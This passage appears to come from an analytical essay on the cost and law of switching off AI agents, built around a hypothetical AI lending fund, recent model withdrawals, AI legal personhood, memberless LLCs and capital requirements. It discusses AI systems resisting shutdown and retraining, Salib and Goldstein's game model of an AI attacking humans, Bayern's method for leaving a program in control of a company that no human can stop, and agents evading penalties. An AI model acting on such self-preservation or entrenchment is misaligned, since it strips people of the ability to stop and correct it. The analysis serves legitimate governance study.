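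Revoking access is the quickest way to protect the cash. But the agent can still promise loans it can no longer pay out, and those promises may bind the fund, so the operator should take the agent off the website at the same time.

A full wind-down will take up to six years if the fund waits for every borrower to repay. The fund can finish sooner by transferring the loans to another company. If the operator suspects a serious fault, the best course is probably to revoke the agent's access immediately and let people or different software carry out the wind-down.

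*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes stopping a component from stopping the process it belongs to. Its main concern is a dangerous process that continues after someone has disabled one machine. The lending fund has the opposite problem, because its operator wants to stop one component, the agent, while repayments are still collected and savers are still paid.

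### Unable or unwilling to stop it

Unlike agents that nobody can stop, the lending agent has an operator who can stop it but may decide not to. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an organisation can keep the legal authority and physical access it needs to intervene, yet find intervention increasingly difficult because it has no workable alternative.

These problems need different remedies. An operator who is afraid to press the stop button won't be helped by a better one, and lowering the cost of shutdown does not help if copies of the agent are running on ten hosts that nobody can identify. An AI system might also resist shutdown, but people can be unable or unwilling to stop even an agent that does not resist.

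### The five parts of the cost

Switch-off cost is the total loss caused by stopping an agent, whoever bears it. It has five parts:

- Lost service: the agent no longer does its work, so a baker who needs an oven has to find another lender.
- Forced sales: the owner has to sell assets quickly and gets less than they are worth.
- Unpaid third parties: savers, suppliers and anyone else who expected money from the agent go without it, at least for a time.
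- Replacement: somebody has to find a successor, check the records and move the contracts and accounts.
- Lost human skill: the people who once did the work have left, or no longer remember how to do it.

The last of these is hard to price because it mostly adds to the other four. If nobody at the fund has assessed a loan for five years, a replacement will take longer to set up and savers will miss more payments. Buyers may also offer less for the loans, since nobody can explain why the agent approved each one.

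### A calculation for the lending fund

Suppose the operator finds a fault and terminates the agent the same day, with no preparation. Nobody else can run the loans, so the fund company sells them. The sale takes three months, and savers receive nothing during that time. The buyer pays 20% less than the loans are worth. Checking and transferring 2,000 loans costs $750 per loan.

Now suppose the fund has a standby operator, a company that has agreed in advance to take over and has practised doing so. The fund keeps its loans. The transfer costs the same, but savers miss only one payment.

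| | Sudden stop | With a tested standby |
|---|---|---|
| Loans sold below value | $8 million | $0 |
| Missed payouts | $0.75 million | $0.25 million |
| Transfer | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Total | $10.25 million | $1.75 million |

If the savers bear the whole cost, the average saver loses $1,025 of the $5,000 she put in after a sudden stop, or $175 with the standby.

These totals are rough. They may be too high, because the fund could make up the missed payouts later and whoever buys the loans cheaply gains some of what the savers lose. But they also leave out the harm to businesses that cannot borrow while the fund is closed.

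The operator has to compare this cost with the risk of carrying on. Suppose fraudsters have learned how to get loans approved, and there is a probability *p* that the fund will lose all $50 million if the agent keeps running. The expected loss from carrying on is *p* × $50 million, so stopping pays when

*p* > switch-off cost / $50 million.

For a sudden stop the threshold is 10.25/50, or 20.5%. With the standby it is 1.75/50, or 3.5%.

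The standby is useful mainly because nobody will know *p* accurately, and it makes false alarms affordable. An operator who thinks there is a one-in-twenty chance of disaster should switch the agent off if there is a standby and leave it running if there isn't. The standby saves $8.5 million each time the fund needs a sudden stop, so at a 5% chance of needing one in a given year, it is worth up to $425,000 a year.

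The threshold without a standby depends heavily on the price of the loans. It falls to 12.5% if the discount is 10% and rises to 36.5% if the discount is 40%. Sealed hardware could raise it further. If the only key to the fund's $10 million in cash disappears with the agent, a sudden stop costs $20.25 million and makes sense only when the risk exceeds 40.5%.

The decision also depends on how far ahead the operator looks. Suppose the risk of losing everything is 2% a month. An operator who looks one month ahead will always carry on, because 2% is far below the 20.5% threshold. But over a year the risk adds up to about 21.5%, which is enough to justify stopping now.

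### When the decision-maker does not bear the whole loss

The calculation so far adds up everyone's losses, but the operator, which decides whether to stop the agent, may care only about its own. Suppose its contract makes it pay the full cost of any interruption it causes, but limits its liability for bad loans to a fifth of the loss. If it stops the agent without a standby, it pays $10.25 million. If it leaves the agent running and the fund loses everything, it pays $10 million. An operator that cared only about its own losses would therefore leave the agent running even if it were certain that the savers would lose all their money.

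With the standby, stopping the agent costs the operator $1.75 million, so the operator would stop it once the risk passed 17.5%. That is still five times the threshold that is best for everyone. Changing the contract so that the operator bore a fifth of both losses would help more, because its threshold would then match the one that is best for everyone.

Some decision-makers have the opposite bias. The company that hosts the agent might earn $40 a week from it and bear none of the $10.25 million. It therefore has a strong incentive to close the account at the first complaint, even one that is probably false.

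Savers bear both kinds of loss, and if they knew that the risk was 30%, most would sensibly accept losing $1,025 to protect $5,000. But they rely on the operator for information, and telling them could start a run. The fund has enough cash to repay only 2,000 average savers in full, so each saver who hears of a problem has a reason to withdraw before the others. An operator that fears this may say nothing and leave the agent on.

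### The entrenchment argument

Some writers expect this reluctance to spread through the whole economy. Their argument has five premises:

1. AI agents do some kinds of work better or more cheaply than people.
2. Firms that do not use agents lose business to firms that do, so they have to adopt them.
3. The alternatives decay, as staff leave and skills and older systems disappear.
4. Switching agents off therefore becomes more and more expensive.
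5. The people who would lose from a shutdown are the ones who decide whether it happens.

If all five are true, agents will keep running even when society as a whole would be better off stopping them.

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and the technology executives Schmidt and Wang make most of this argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on national security. In their account, AI systems begin by writing emails and later run departments and supply chains too complicated for any human to manage. Nobody intends to surrender control, but each step saves time or money. They expect that essential markets and infrastructure will eventually depend on AI so heavily that removing it would risk collapse. They compare this with power grids, which nobody can shut off without doing immense harm.

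The comparison is fair for AI as a whole but misleading for a single agent. Engineers regularly take individual power stations out of service because other stations can supply the same customers.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the second and third premises. It predicts that companies that insist on strict human oversight will fall behind those that give AI more authority. It also describes "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people stop developing a skill because they expect machines to take it over. A student who thinks agents will soon assess all small-business loans has little reason to train as a loan officer, so the supply of loan officers may shrink before the agents can do the job well.

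Kulveit and colleagues also support the fifth premise, since they expect companies that profit from AI to use their wealth to influence governments and public opinion. Donnat's *Governing AI Economic Agency* adds that switching costs rise quickly once agents are part of a firm's technology, its business model and its customers' expectations. All three papers argue from incentives, and none measures how much it costs to remove an agent.

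### Arthur's model of lock-in

Adoption of a technology can reinforce itself even when many firms would have preferred a different one. In a 1989 paper on competing technologies, the economist W. Brian Arthur argued that a technology can become more attractive as more people adopt it. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, lists three causes: users learn how to work with it, it becomes more useful when others have it too, and producing more of it makes it cheaper.

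In a simplified version of Arthur's model, lenders choose, one after another, between AI agents and human loan officers. Half of the lenders are better suited to agents and half to humans. The option that suits a lender is worth $100,000 a year to it, and the other is worth $70,000. Each earlier lender that chose an option adds $1,000 to that option's value, because suppliers improve it and more people know how to use it.

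At first each lender takes the option that suits it. The lenders arrive in random order, so the lead shifts back and forth between agents and humans. But if agents ever lead by more than 30 lenders, the extra value is over $30,000, and even a lender better suited to humans will choose agents. Every new lender then chooses agents too, and the lead keeps growing. Human loan officers would have won if the random order had given them such a lead first.

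Hila applies the idea to people who let AI do their thinking. Each user saves effort by checking the output less, but if everyone does so, shared standards of accuracy fall. Hila models this as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off.

Arthur's model is an imperfect guide to switching off agents. Its adopters choose once and never reconsider, whereas the savers and borrowers of a failing fund would want to leave. Lock-in also requires the benefits of popularity to keep growing. If those benefits stopped at $20,000, they could never outweigh a $30,000 difference in suitability, and some lenders would always employ humans. Hila treats locked-in outcomes as stable only until conditions change, for example when users notice too many errors and switch to another approach.

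Economists disagree about how often people get stuck with an inferior technology. The usual example is the QWERTY keyboard, but Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued in 1990 that the evidence for a better layout was weak. They reasoned that if the gain from switching were large, somebody could profit by organising the switch.

### How well the premises hold up

The evidence for the first premise is uneven. Even the best agents still fail most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. But the argument does not require agents to be better than people at everything. An agent that makes slightly worse lending decisions than loan officers may replace them if it costs a tenth as much.

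The second premise is plausible but too strong. Suppose the fund keeps a few loan officers in reserve for $300,000 a year, or 0.6% of its savers' money. A rival without reserve staff could pay savers 6.6% instead of 6%, and some savers would move their money there. Others would accept the lower return if they understood why the fund kept the loan officers, just as many people keep money in insured bank accounts that pay less than riskier investments.

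Firms also do not always buy the most capable AI. The Ukrainian news report *Користувачі масово відмовляються від найкращих продуктів Anthropic на користь дешевих аналогів* (24tv.ua) cites an analysis by the payments company Ramp of transactions at 70,000 US companies. Spending on Fable 5, Anthropic's most expensive model, levelled off at 11% of what those companies spent on Anthropic's AI tools. The companies kept it for the hardest tasks and gave routine work to cheaper models, including older Anthropic models and open models from China.

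This is good evidence that customers can switch models, which weakens the third premise when only one agent has to stop. But the companies replaced one AI with another, and the figures do not show that any of them could have gone back to employing people. If every fund uses an agent, savers in a failed fund can easily move to another, but society may still be unable to do without agents.

Sienicki and Sienicki think organisations can stop alternatives from decaying by keeping independent backup systems and human expertise, and by testing the changeover. They warn that a backup helps only if it does not share the fault that made the shutdown necessary. If fraudsters had found a weakness in an agent's model, for example, a standby operator whose agent ran on the same model would be little use. The second premise also gives reason to doubt that firms will keep backups voluntarily, because backups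 cost money even in years when nothing goes wrong.

The fourth premise needs more care than its supporters give it, because a larger fund costs more to shut down but can also lose more if it is left running. If the fund grew tenfold, a sudden stop would cost $102.5 million and the possible loss would be $500 million, so the threshold would remain 20.5%. Entrenchment gets worse only if the switch-off cost grows faster than the possible loss. That could happen if buyers demanded a 35% discount to take $400 million of loans at once, which would raise the cost to $162.5 million and the threshold to 32.5%.

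The fifth premise holds for an operator with the one-sided contract described above, but not for a hosting company or a government department that loses nothing when the agent stops. Such decision-makers behaved very differently in two recent withdrawals of AI models.

### OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released a new model, GPT-5, and removed its predecessor, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users protested. Some had built their working habits around GPT-4o, and others missed its warmer manner and said they had lost a friend. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said paying subscribers would be able to use GPT-4o again. It was back within days, and Altman promised plenty of notice before any future removal. Developers who used the model through OpenAI's programming interface had access to it throughout.

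OpenAI was able to stop offering GPT-4o, but it changed its mind because customers objected. This supports the claim that dependence makes a company reluctant to switch a system off, even when a newer one is available. Giving in was easy for OpenAI, though, because it only had to run an older model for longer. If the lending fund's operator gave in to its savers and restarted a faulty agent, it would put their $50 million at risk again.

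The case also shows that reluctance can fade. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice, and said only about 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day. Some of them objected, but this time OpenAI did not restore it.

The GPT-4o case is weak evidence about financial dependence. GPT-4o did not hold its users' money or owe them payments, and no court could have ordered OpenAI to compensate them for a change of tone. The savers' losses would be easier to measure and would give them legal claims, so they would probably put more pressure on an operator.

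### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards offered to selected partners. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. The order covered the company's own foreign employees, according to a company statement quoted on the blog of programmer Willison (2026). Anthropic's other models remained available.

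Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported the suspension in Fortune the next day. The government had acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said weaker models could find the same software flaws, but it trained an additional filter to block the technique. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and users regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

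The users' losses seem to have been small. *Total Recall*, an analysis by the research firm Forrester, considered substantial harm to businesses unlikely because most had not yet built the three-day-old model into their products. StudioMeyer (2026) wrote that it lost the model mid-task, switched to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and carried on, because it kept its code and the AI's working notes outside the model. This is one firm's account of its own good planning, and the same post says most teams that rely on a single model would have had to stop.

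Switching to another model is not always safe. The consultancy Gartner advised companies not to rely on Anthropic's automatic switch to its other models, and to pause any work that could not tolerate a change in quality, safety behaviour or tool use. In a lending agent, for example, a different model might approve borrowers that the first would have refused, so the operator would need to test the new model on old applications before letting it lend.

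Even the original model may behave differently when it returns. Anthropic acknowledged that its new filter would block more harmless coding requests. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* reports that the testing group BridgeMind measured a fall in the model's debugging score from 86.2 to 25.9 after its return. Nobody has independently verified that result.

Anthropic next planned to restrict Fable 5 by removing it from ordinary subscriptions after 7 July and charging for each use. But according to Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026), it extended access to 12 July after an online backlash. It then announced that the more expensive subscriptions would include the model from 20 July. Willison (2026) attributes this to competition, especially from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, since few people would pay $100 or $200 a month for a plan without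 the company's best model.

In one episode the government made the decision, ended access within hours and bore little of the loss. In the other the decision was Anthropic's, and it stood to lose subscribers and backed down. This complicates the objection that interchangeable models make shutdown easier. Users who can switch to a rival lose less when a model disappears, but the company that withdraws it may lose more because those users can leave.

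As evidence about financial dependence, the suspension mostly shows that a firm can replace the model behind an agent. If the lending agent had run on Fable 5, the fund would still have had its loans, bank account and debts, and the operator could have connected another model. The suspension shows little about what happens when people lose the agent itself, because almost nobody yet depended on anything built with Fable 5.

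### A closer financial comparison

The collapse of Synapse, a US financial technology company, is a better guide to the losses, although it involved no AI agent. Synapse's software connected savings apps to the banks that held customers' money, and recorded how much each customer had. The company filed for bankruptcy in April 2024. The next month, its systems stopped working with the banks' systems, and more than 100,000 people lost access to about $265 million.

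The money was in ordinary banks, and no cryptographic key was missing. The banks froze the accounts because they could not tell from the records how much each customer should get. The bankruptcy trustee estimated that the banks held between $65 million and $96 million less than customers were owed. Some people waited many months for their savings, and some received only a small part of them.

A standby operator for the lending fund would therefore need to keep an up-to-date copy of every saver's balance and check it regularly against the bank's figures. Without that copy, even a standby operator with trained staff could miss far more than one monthly payment.

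## Should an AI system be a legal person?

Synapse's customers could claim against a bankrupt company and several banks. If nobody could identify a company behind the lending fund, its savers would have only the software to claim against, and a court cannot hear a case against software. Some scholars would change that by giving AI systems legal personhood. Four US states have passed laws that forbid it. Argentina's government has proposed companies that AI would run and humans would be responsible for.

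### What personhood confers

A legal person can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Humans, companies and government agencies are legal persons. *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) notes that ships, animals and trees are not legal persons, and that the law treats a computer program as mere property, however capable it is.

Legal personhood does not require consciousness. Companies have no feelings, but legislatures let them own things because it is useful. In 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person so that guardians could defend its interests. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026), which cites the river, describes personhood as a bundle of rights, duties and powers that lawmakers can arrange to suit their purpose. For example, a company can own a factory but cannot vote. Similarly, a legislature could let an AI system own a bank account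 without deciding whether it has experiences. It could also protect a conscious AI from cruelty without letting it own anything, as many countries do with animals.

Legal personhood would help people who depend on an agent, or who want to stop one, if it made the agent easier to sue, its money easier to freeze and its business easier to dissolve. It would hurt them if it gave the agent a right to keep running. Legal status tends to bring both, because an entity that others can sue can usually sue them too. When a regulator orders a company to close, for example, the company can hire lawyers and ask a judge to suspend the order while it keeps trading.

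### Companies with no human members

An AI system may not need a new status if it can direct an entity that already has one. The usual candidate is the limited liability company (LLC), an American business form whose owners, called members, generally do not have to pay its debts. A private contract, the operating agreement, determines how it makes decisions. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that these rules already let software act much like a legal person. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out four steps:

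1. A founder registers an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular program decides.
3. She transfers the program's hardware and intellectual property to the company.
4. She resigns, which leaves the company with no members.

The second step matters most. Bayern (2016) explains in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* that an enforceable agreement can give legal effect to whatever state an algorithm is in. Businesses already do something similar when they sign a lease whose rent follows a published price index. The company still holds the rights and the program has none, but the program decides how the company uses them.

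The lawyer Matthew Scherer objects to the fourth step. New York's statute defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons", so he thinks a company without members stops being an LLC and courts would not let it continue. Bayern replies that the definition cannot rule out memberless LLCs, because the same statute lets an LLC continue for a time after its last member leaves. But that period is for finding a new member, so it only weakly supports the case for a company that will never have one. LoPucki also finds Bayern's reading questionable.

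The founder can instead create two LLCs, make each the only member of the other, and resign from both. Each company then has a member, as the statute requires, but no human is a member of either. LoPucki accepts that this could work, and according to Bayern, Scherer seems to accept it too.

Alternatively, the company can have human members with no power. In Bayern's example, an LLC has 1,000 members chosen largely at random, and 990 of them must agree to any change. The founder pays 20 members to vote against everything. Even if the other 980 all want to stop the program, they are ten votes short.

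If one state allows such arrangements, companies that use them can do business in the other states too. Under the internal affairs doctrine, US courts generally apply the law of a company's home state to questions about how it is governed.

### What difference the missing humans make

A company without humans would offer most businesses no advantage. An owner can keep the profits while an agent runs her company, so she has no reason to resign. In a post on an Oxford law blog, Bayern (2019) also doubts that an LLC with no members really differs from one with thousands of members who can act only unanimously.

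The owner of an ordinary company can close it down, and a court can order her to. If a company has no members, or 1,000 powerless ones, anyone who wants to stop the agent has to persuade a court or the state to end the company.

LoPucki thinks this could contribute to a catastrophe. He calls an entity algorithmic only if a program makes its decisions without human participation and no human can still modify the program. The lending fund does not qualify, because its operator can rewrite the agent's instructions. LoPucki expects algorithmic entities to do best in crime, because the threat of prison does not deter a program and the company gives it an identity that conceals that it is a program. He doubts that governments would respond, because they compete to sell company registrations, which brought in more than a quarter of Delaware's revenue around 2005.

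Anonymity adds to the problem. When LoPucki wrote, most US states did not ask who owned a new company. Congress passed a law in 2021 requiring companies to disclose their owners, which Brensing counts as part of an answer. But in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

Crime is probably not the best reason to worry about these companies, though. A criminal agent can already take payment through a cryptocurrency wallet, and an agent with an LLC is easier to sue than one with only a wallet. An LLC must name someone in its home state to accept legal papers for it, and it usually has to file reports and pay fees to keep existing. Bayern acknowledges that the state could seek to dissolve the LLC, and that the LLC could lose any lawsuit it failed to answer.

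Enforcing the judgment is harder, because dissolving the company does not turn off the program or release coins whose only key is in sealed hardware. The company's rights also protect the program indirectly. LoPucki lists privacy, freedom from unreasonable searches and the right to a lawyer. The police would generally need a warrant to search the company's server room, and a host that cut off the program might be sued for breach of contract.

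### State laws against AI personhood

Idaho banned legal personhood for AI in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Tennessee has passed a similar bill, although The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* still listed it as pending in late June 2026. The article also lists pending bills in Ohio, South Carolina, Washington and Missouri, and reports that Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed one by 94 votes to 2.

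Such a ban may change little, as Utah's law shows. *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)* (2024), listed in AGORA, a database of AI laws, bars courts, legislatures and other public bodies that make rules or decide cases from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI. It does the same for lakes, plants, weather and astronomical objects. The law does not mention companies that AI directs. Bayern's founder never asks anyone to recognise her program as a person, because the LLC is the person, and it would remain one. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights group, has challenged the law for violating the separation of powers, and the case was pending in June.

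The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* is more ambitious. As introduced, section 1357.04 would bar AI systems from serving as an "officer, director, manager, or similar role" in any legal entity, and any attempt to appoint one would be void.

This comes closer to blocking Bayern's method, since a court could decide that a program which makes all of an LLC's decisions has a "similar role". But the operating agreement can commit the company to act on the program's output without appointing the program to anything, much as a lease can tie a tenant's rent to an index. The section also leaves open what happens to contracts the AI has already made. If a void appointment meant that the program had no authority, the fund might try to disown a loan it regretted. Ohio would also struggle to apply the section to an LLC from another state because of the internal affairs doctrine.

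Section 1357.05 bars AI systems from owning property, including financial accounts and digital assets. All assets "generated, managed, or otherwise associated with an AI system" belong to the person responsible for its "development, deployment, or operation". Those could be three different parties. In the lending fund, one company may have developed the model, the fund company deployed the agent, and a software firm operates it. The agent manages the fund company's $10 million, so on a literal reading the money might belong to the software firm, whose creditors could take it in a bankruptcy. A court would probably avoid that result by treating the fund company as the responsible person. The drafters could remove the doubt by limiting the section to assets that have no other owner.

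The liability rules are clearer. An AI system's owner or user is responsible for the harm it causes, and its developer may be liable for defects. The AI cannot be held liable. A victim may pursue the people behind a company if, for example, they deliberately gave an AI subsidiary too little money to pay damages.

Exclusion laws give the agent no right to keep running, and Ohio's bill would make suing easier by identifying the defendant. But they don't help a victim who cannot find the owner, because a court needs a person or a bank to carry out an order freezing assets. The Regulatory Review criticizes the laws for having no expiry date and no provision for review as the science of machine consciousness develops. This is a fair criticism of declaring AI "nonsentient", as Ohio's bill does, but a much weaker one of the rules on property and liability, which do not depend on the science.

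### Argentina's automated companies

In June 2026 Argentina's president, Javier Milei, announced a bill to create "non-human corporations". According to the news outlet CNA, he wrote in the Financial Times that they could operate without human employees, with AI agents or robots exercising independent judgement in unpredictable environments. *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026) says such a corporation could sign contracts and hold assets on its own, and that human shareholders would be optional.

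The bill relies on humans more than that description suggests. It defines an "automated company" as a company of any existing type that pursues its business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees for its ordinary operations (quoted in Abel, 2026, *Milei y el proyecto para crear empresas dirigidas por IA*). The company must declare this in its articles and include the word "Automatizada" in its name.

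A company without employees can still have people in charge. CNA reports that a human administrator would have to oversee the automated company. Administrators could use AI to make decisions but would remain responsible for supervising the outcome, and the company would be liable for any damage its AI caused.

The bill would also create a legal form for decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs. Stanciuc reports, from legal analyses of the draft, that a DAO would need a human representative for acts that require a person's signature, and a human promoter with unlimited liability for its obligations at formation. Users of its tokens would have to identify themselves. A former president of Bitcoin Argentina told CNA that this would be difficult for an industry built around anonymity.

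The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that the law could not hold an AI agent accountable, because the agent has no money to lose and no body to imprison. Milei replied that bankruptcy, confiscation or forced liquidation could deter an agent that values its survival or its resources. Pearson reports the exchange in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, an essay on AI and financial liability.

Milei's reply assumes an agent that wants to survive, and such an agent would also have a reason to resist shutdown. It is safer to threaten a human with the loss of money. The bill does roughly that, so it is better than Milei's argument for it.

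An automated lending fund would be about as easy to sue, freeze and dissolve as any other Argentine company, and the company, not its AI, would hold the legal rights. But the human administrator could be a clerk who lends his name to 200 companies and understands none of them. He could supervise the agent usefully only if he could see what it was doing and stop it. A promoter's liability for obligations at the company's formation would also do little for savers who paid in a year later.

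The bill was still in committee in Congress on 2 October 2026, according to Abel.

### Contract and property rights for AI

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes letting some AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as companies can. The proposal concerns artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Salib and Goldstein expect such systems to have some goals that humans do not share.

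A company that owned such a system would want to turn it off or retrain it. The system would have reason to prevent this, because it could not achieve its goals after a shutdown. Salib and Goldstein model the conflict as a prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs below are invented. Each pair lists the humans' payoff first and the AI's second.

| | AI stays peaceful | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans stay peaceful | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
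| Humans attack | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each side gets one point more by attacking, whatever the other side does. Both therefore attack and get 1 point each, although they would each have got 3 if both had stayed peaceful.

Now suppose that courts enforce contracts between humans and AI, and that trade gives each side 5 extra points as long as neither attacks. Each side then gets 8 points if both stay peaceful, so a side that expects peace has no reason to attack. A side that expects an attack should still attack, since it would get 1 point instead of 0. With these numbers, staying peaceful is the better choice if the other side has more than a one in five chance of doing the same. Trade makes peace achievable but does not guarantee it, and Salib and Goldstein say that their proposal is not a panacea.

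They do not think a right against shutdown would work on its own. Such a right mostly benefits AI systems at humans' expense, so it creates no new wealth for the two sides to share. Humans also could not credibly promise to respect it as AI systems became more capable.

But contract and property rights could also make shutdown harder. Suppose an AI system has paid a data centre for a year of computing. If the data centre cuts the system off at the developer's request, the system could sue for breach of contract, and a court might order the data centre to restore the service.

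In return, people could sue the AI and collect from its property. Salib and Goldstein argue that legal duties for such systems depend on these rights, because further penalties would do little to deter a system that already expects humans to switch it off. This might be a reasonable bargain with an AI system that humans could not control anyway, but it would be a bad one with the lending agent, because its operator can stop it within a minute and would be giving up that power for nothing.

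### A human holding company above the AI's company

Brensing proposes a pair of ordinary companies. An AI runs the daily business of the operating company, which makes contracts and holds assets. A human controls the holding company, which owns the operating company and can veto its decisions or shut it down. Certain events, such as a crime or a serious security breach, automatically suspend the AI's autonomy. If the experiment fails, the holding company takes direct control, discloses what happened and distributes the remaining assets. Brensing reports that a pilot in Cyprus is under development.

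A claimant could find both companies, and a court could order a human to stop the AI, but the plan does less to ensure that victims are paid. Brensing describes the holding company as bearing ultimate liability, but a parent company does not ordinarily owe its subsidiary's debts. Courts make exceptions when owners abuse the structure to avoid their obligations. If the operating company had $50,000 and its AI caused $2 million of damage, the victims would have to prove such abuse to recover the other $1.95 million from the holding company.

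Joanna Bryson and two colleagues raised a similar objection in 2017, when the European Parliament was considering "electronic persons". They warned that companies would use AI persons to shield themselves from liability. A written guarantee from Brensing's holding company would answer much of their objection.

Brensing also wants the risk of bad publicity and legal action to discourage arbitrary shutdowns, and counts self-preservation among the operating company's legally recognised interests. Half of the company's net profits would go to research, legal work and political advocacy on AI governance and the possible recognition of AI systems. The human could still switch the AI off, but the AI's earnings would help fund a campaign that could eventually restrict that power.

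### Making agents hold capital

Pearson considers untethered agents, whose actions nobody can in practice trace to a legally accountable person or institution. An agent's creator may have died, may live beyond the reach of foreign courts, or may control it through a shell company with no money. Pearson explores a legal requirement that such agents hold capital, as banks must, but does not recommend it.

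A penalty deters an agent only up to the value of what it can lose. Legal economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Suppose an agent can gain $30,000 by skipping a safety check, with a 10% chance of causing $1 million of damage. The expected damage is $100,000, which is more than the gain, so society is better off if the agent does the check. But if the agent has only $100,000 to lose, its expected loss is $10,000, and it gains $20,000 on average by skipping the check.

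The agent would need more than $300,000 of capital before the threat of losing it outweighed the gain, or more than $600,000 if victims could trace the agent only half the time. Even then it could not pay the full $1 million. Compulsory insurance might cover the difference, as it does for drivers. But insurers base premiums partly on past losses, and an agent that could discard its identity after each accident would always look like a new customer with no losses.

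The arithmetic works only if the agent has a lasting identity, values money and has assets that a court can reach. Pearson finds problems with each condition. A program can act through several companies at once, edit its own instructions so that fines no longer influence it, or keep its wealth in a currency that courts cannot trace. Pearson also describes an "incidence problem", in which the combination of model, code and context that makes a decision may not be the entity that pays for it.

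If an agent must post capital to register, it must already be able to earn the capital outside the system, unless someone lends it the money. Pearson expects capital requirements to work mainly on agents that already tend to obey the law.

An independent custodian should hold the reserve, so that the agent cannot spend the money set aside for victims on its own running costs.

A reserve would give victims something to freeze, even if the agent is not a legal person. Pearson cites the scholar Shruti Rajagopalan on maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay claims even if the owner is unknown. The US government used a comparable procedure in 2020, when it brought United States v. Approximately 69,370 Bitcoin to claim coins that a hacker had taken from Silk Road, an online drug market. This kind of case gives the agent no rights. But the hacker had agreed to give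 up the bitcoin, and an agent with the only key to its wallet might not agree.

### Duties without rights

*Law-Following AI* (2025) proposes giving AI agents legal duties but not necessarily any rights. The law would treat them as "legal actors" and require developers to design them to obey the law. An agent would then refuse an illegal order from its principal. The article contrasts this with an "AI henchman", which breaks the law whenever doing so serves its principal overall.

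Earlier proposals of this kind assumed that programmers would have to translate each rule into code. Current language models can read statutes and reason about them with some reliability, so developers could instead train agents to follow the law in general. The proposal focuses on fundamental rules, such as central parts of criminal and constitutional law. The case for it is strongest in government, where immunity often protects officials and the state from lawsuits. A government agency might have to show that an AI agent follows the law before using it.

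Duties alone would not make the lending agent worth suing, because it would own nothing. But they could make it easier to freeze and stop, and it would have no right to refuse a shutdown. If its duties included obeying court orders, an agent with the only key to the fund's $10 million could transfer the money to a liquidator on a judge's order. It would need a reliable way to recognise a genuine order, or thieves would send it forged ones.

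This approach works only if the developer builds in this obedience and the training succeeds. Someone who deliberately releases an unstoppable agent can leave the obedience out.

### Liability when there is no company

Courts can sometimes find a defendant even when a project's organisers have tried to leave no one to sue. Ooki DAO ran blockchain software that let people make leveraged bets on cryptocurrency prices. Its founders first ran the software through an ordinary LLC, then transferred control to holders of a token, telling them this would help protect the project from regulators.

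In September 2022 a US regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, sued the DAO for running an illegal trading business. It delivered the lawsuit through the help chat on the DAO's website and a post in its online forum. The judge accepted this method but also had the regulator serve the two founders, who held tokens. Nobody appeared in court for the DAO, and in June 2023 the judge ruled against it by default. He treated it as an unincorporated association, a group of people who pursue a common purpose without registering a company. He imposed a penalty of $643,542, banned the DAO from trading and ordered its website closed.

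The ruling is a weak precedent because the DAO never argued its side. It also depended on the association being made up of people, the token holders who voted on the DAO's affairs, and an agent that belongs to nobody has no such members.

Voting can also expose members to a project's debts. In a separate case, customers of the same project sued after a hacker stole about $55 million. Another federal judge in California let them argue that the token holders were partners, which could make each holder liable for the whole loss. If the lending fund had no company and its 10,000 savers voted on its policies, the savers might owe its debts. This risk is a good reason to register a company, even under rules as demanding as Argentina's.

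Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This helps victims who can find a human to sue. Suppose the lending agent confuses two people and reports the wrong one to a credit bureau as a defaulter, and her bank then cancels her overdraft. She would probably sue for negligence, because she has never dealt with the fund and so has no contract to rely on.

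The operator could not defend itself by saying the agent had acted on its own. But she would still have to prove that the operator was careless and that this caused her loss. If the operator had tested the agent properly and could not have foreseen the mistake, she might get nothing. Ohio's bill could help her more, because it would make the owner or user responsible for any harm the AI causes and does not expressly require carelessness.

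## Control through banks and payment systems

Someone harmed by an AI agent may be able to find the agent's bank even if they can't find the company behind it. The bank can stop the agent's payments the same day, without knowing who wrote the software or where it runs. A bank is one kind of access point, meaning a service that an agent needs and that can refuse to serve it. Others include card networks, cryptocurrency exchanges and stablecoin issuers.

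### Denton's case for financial control

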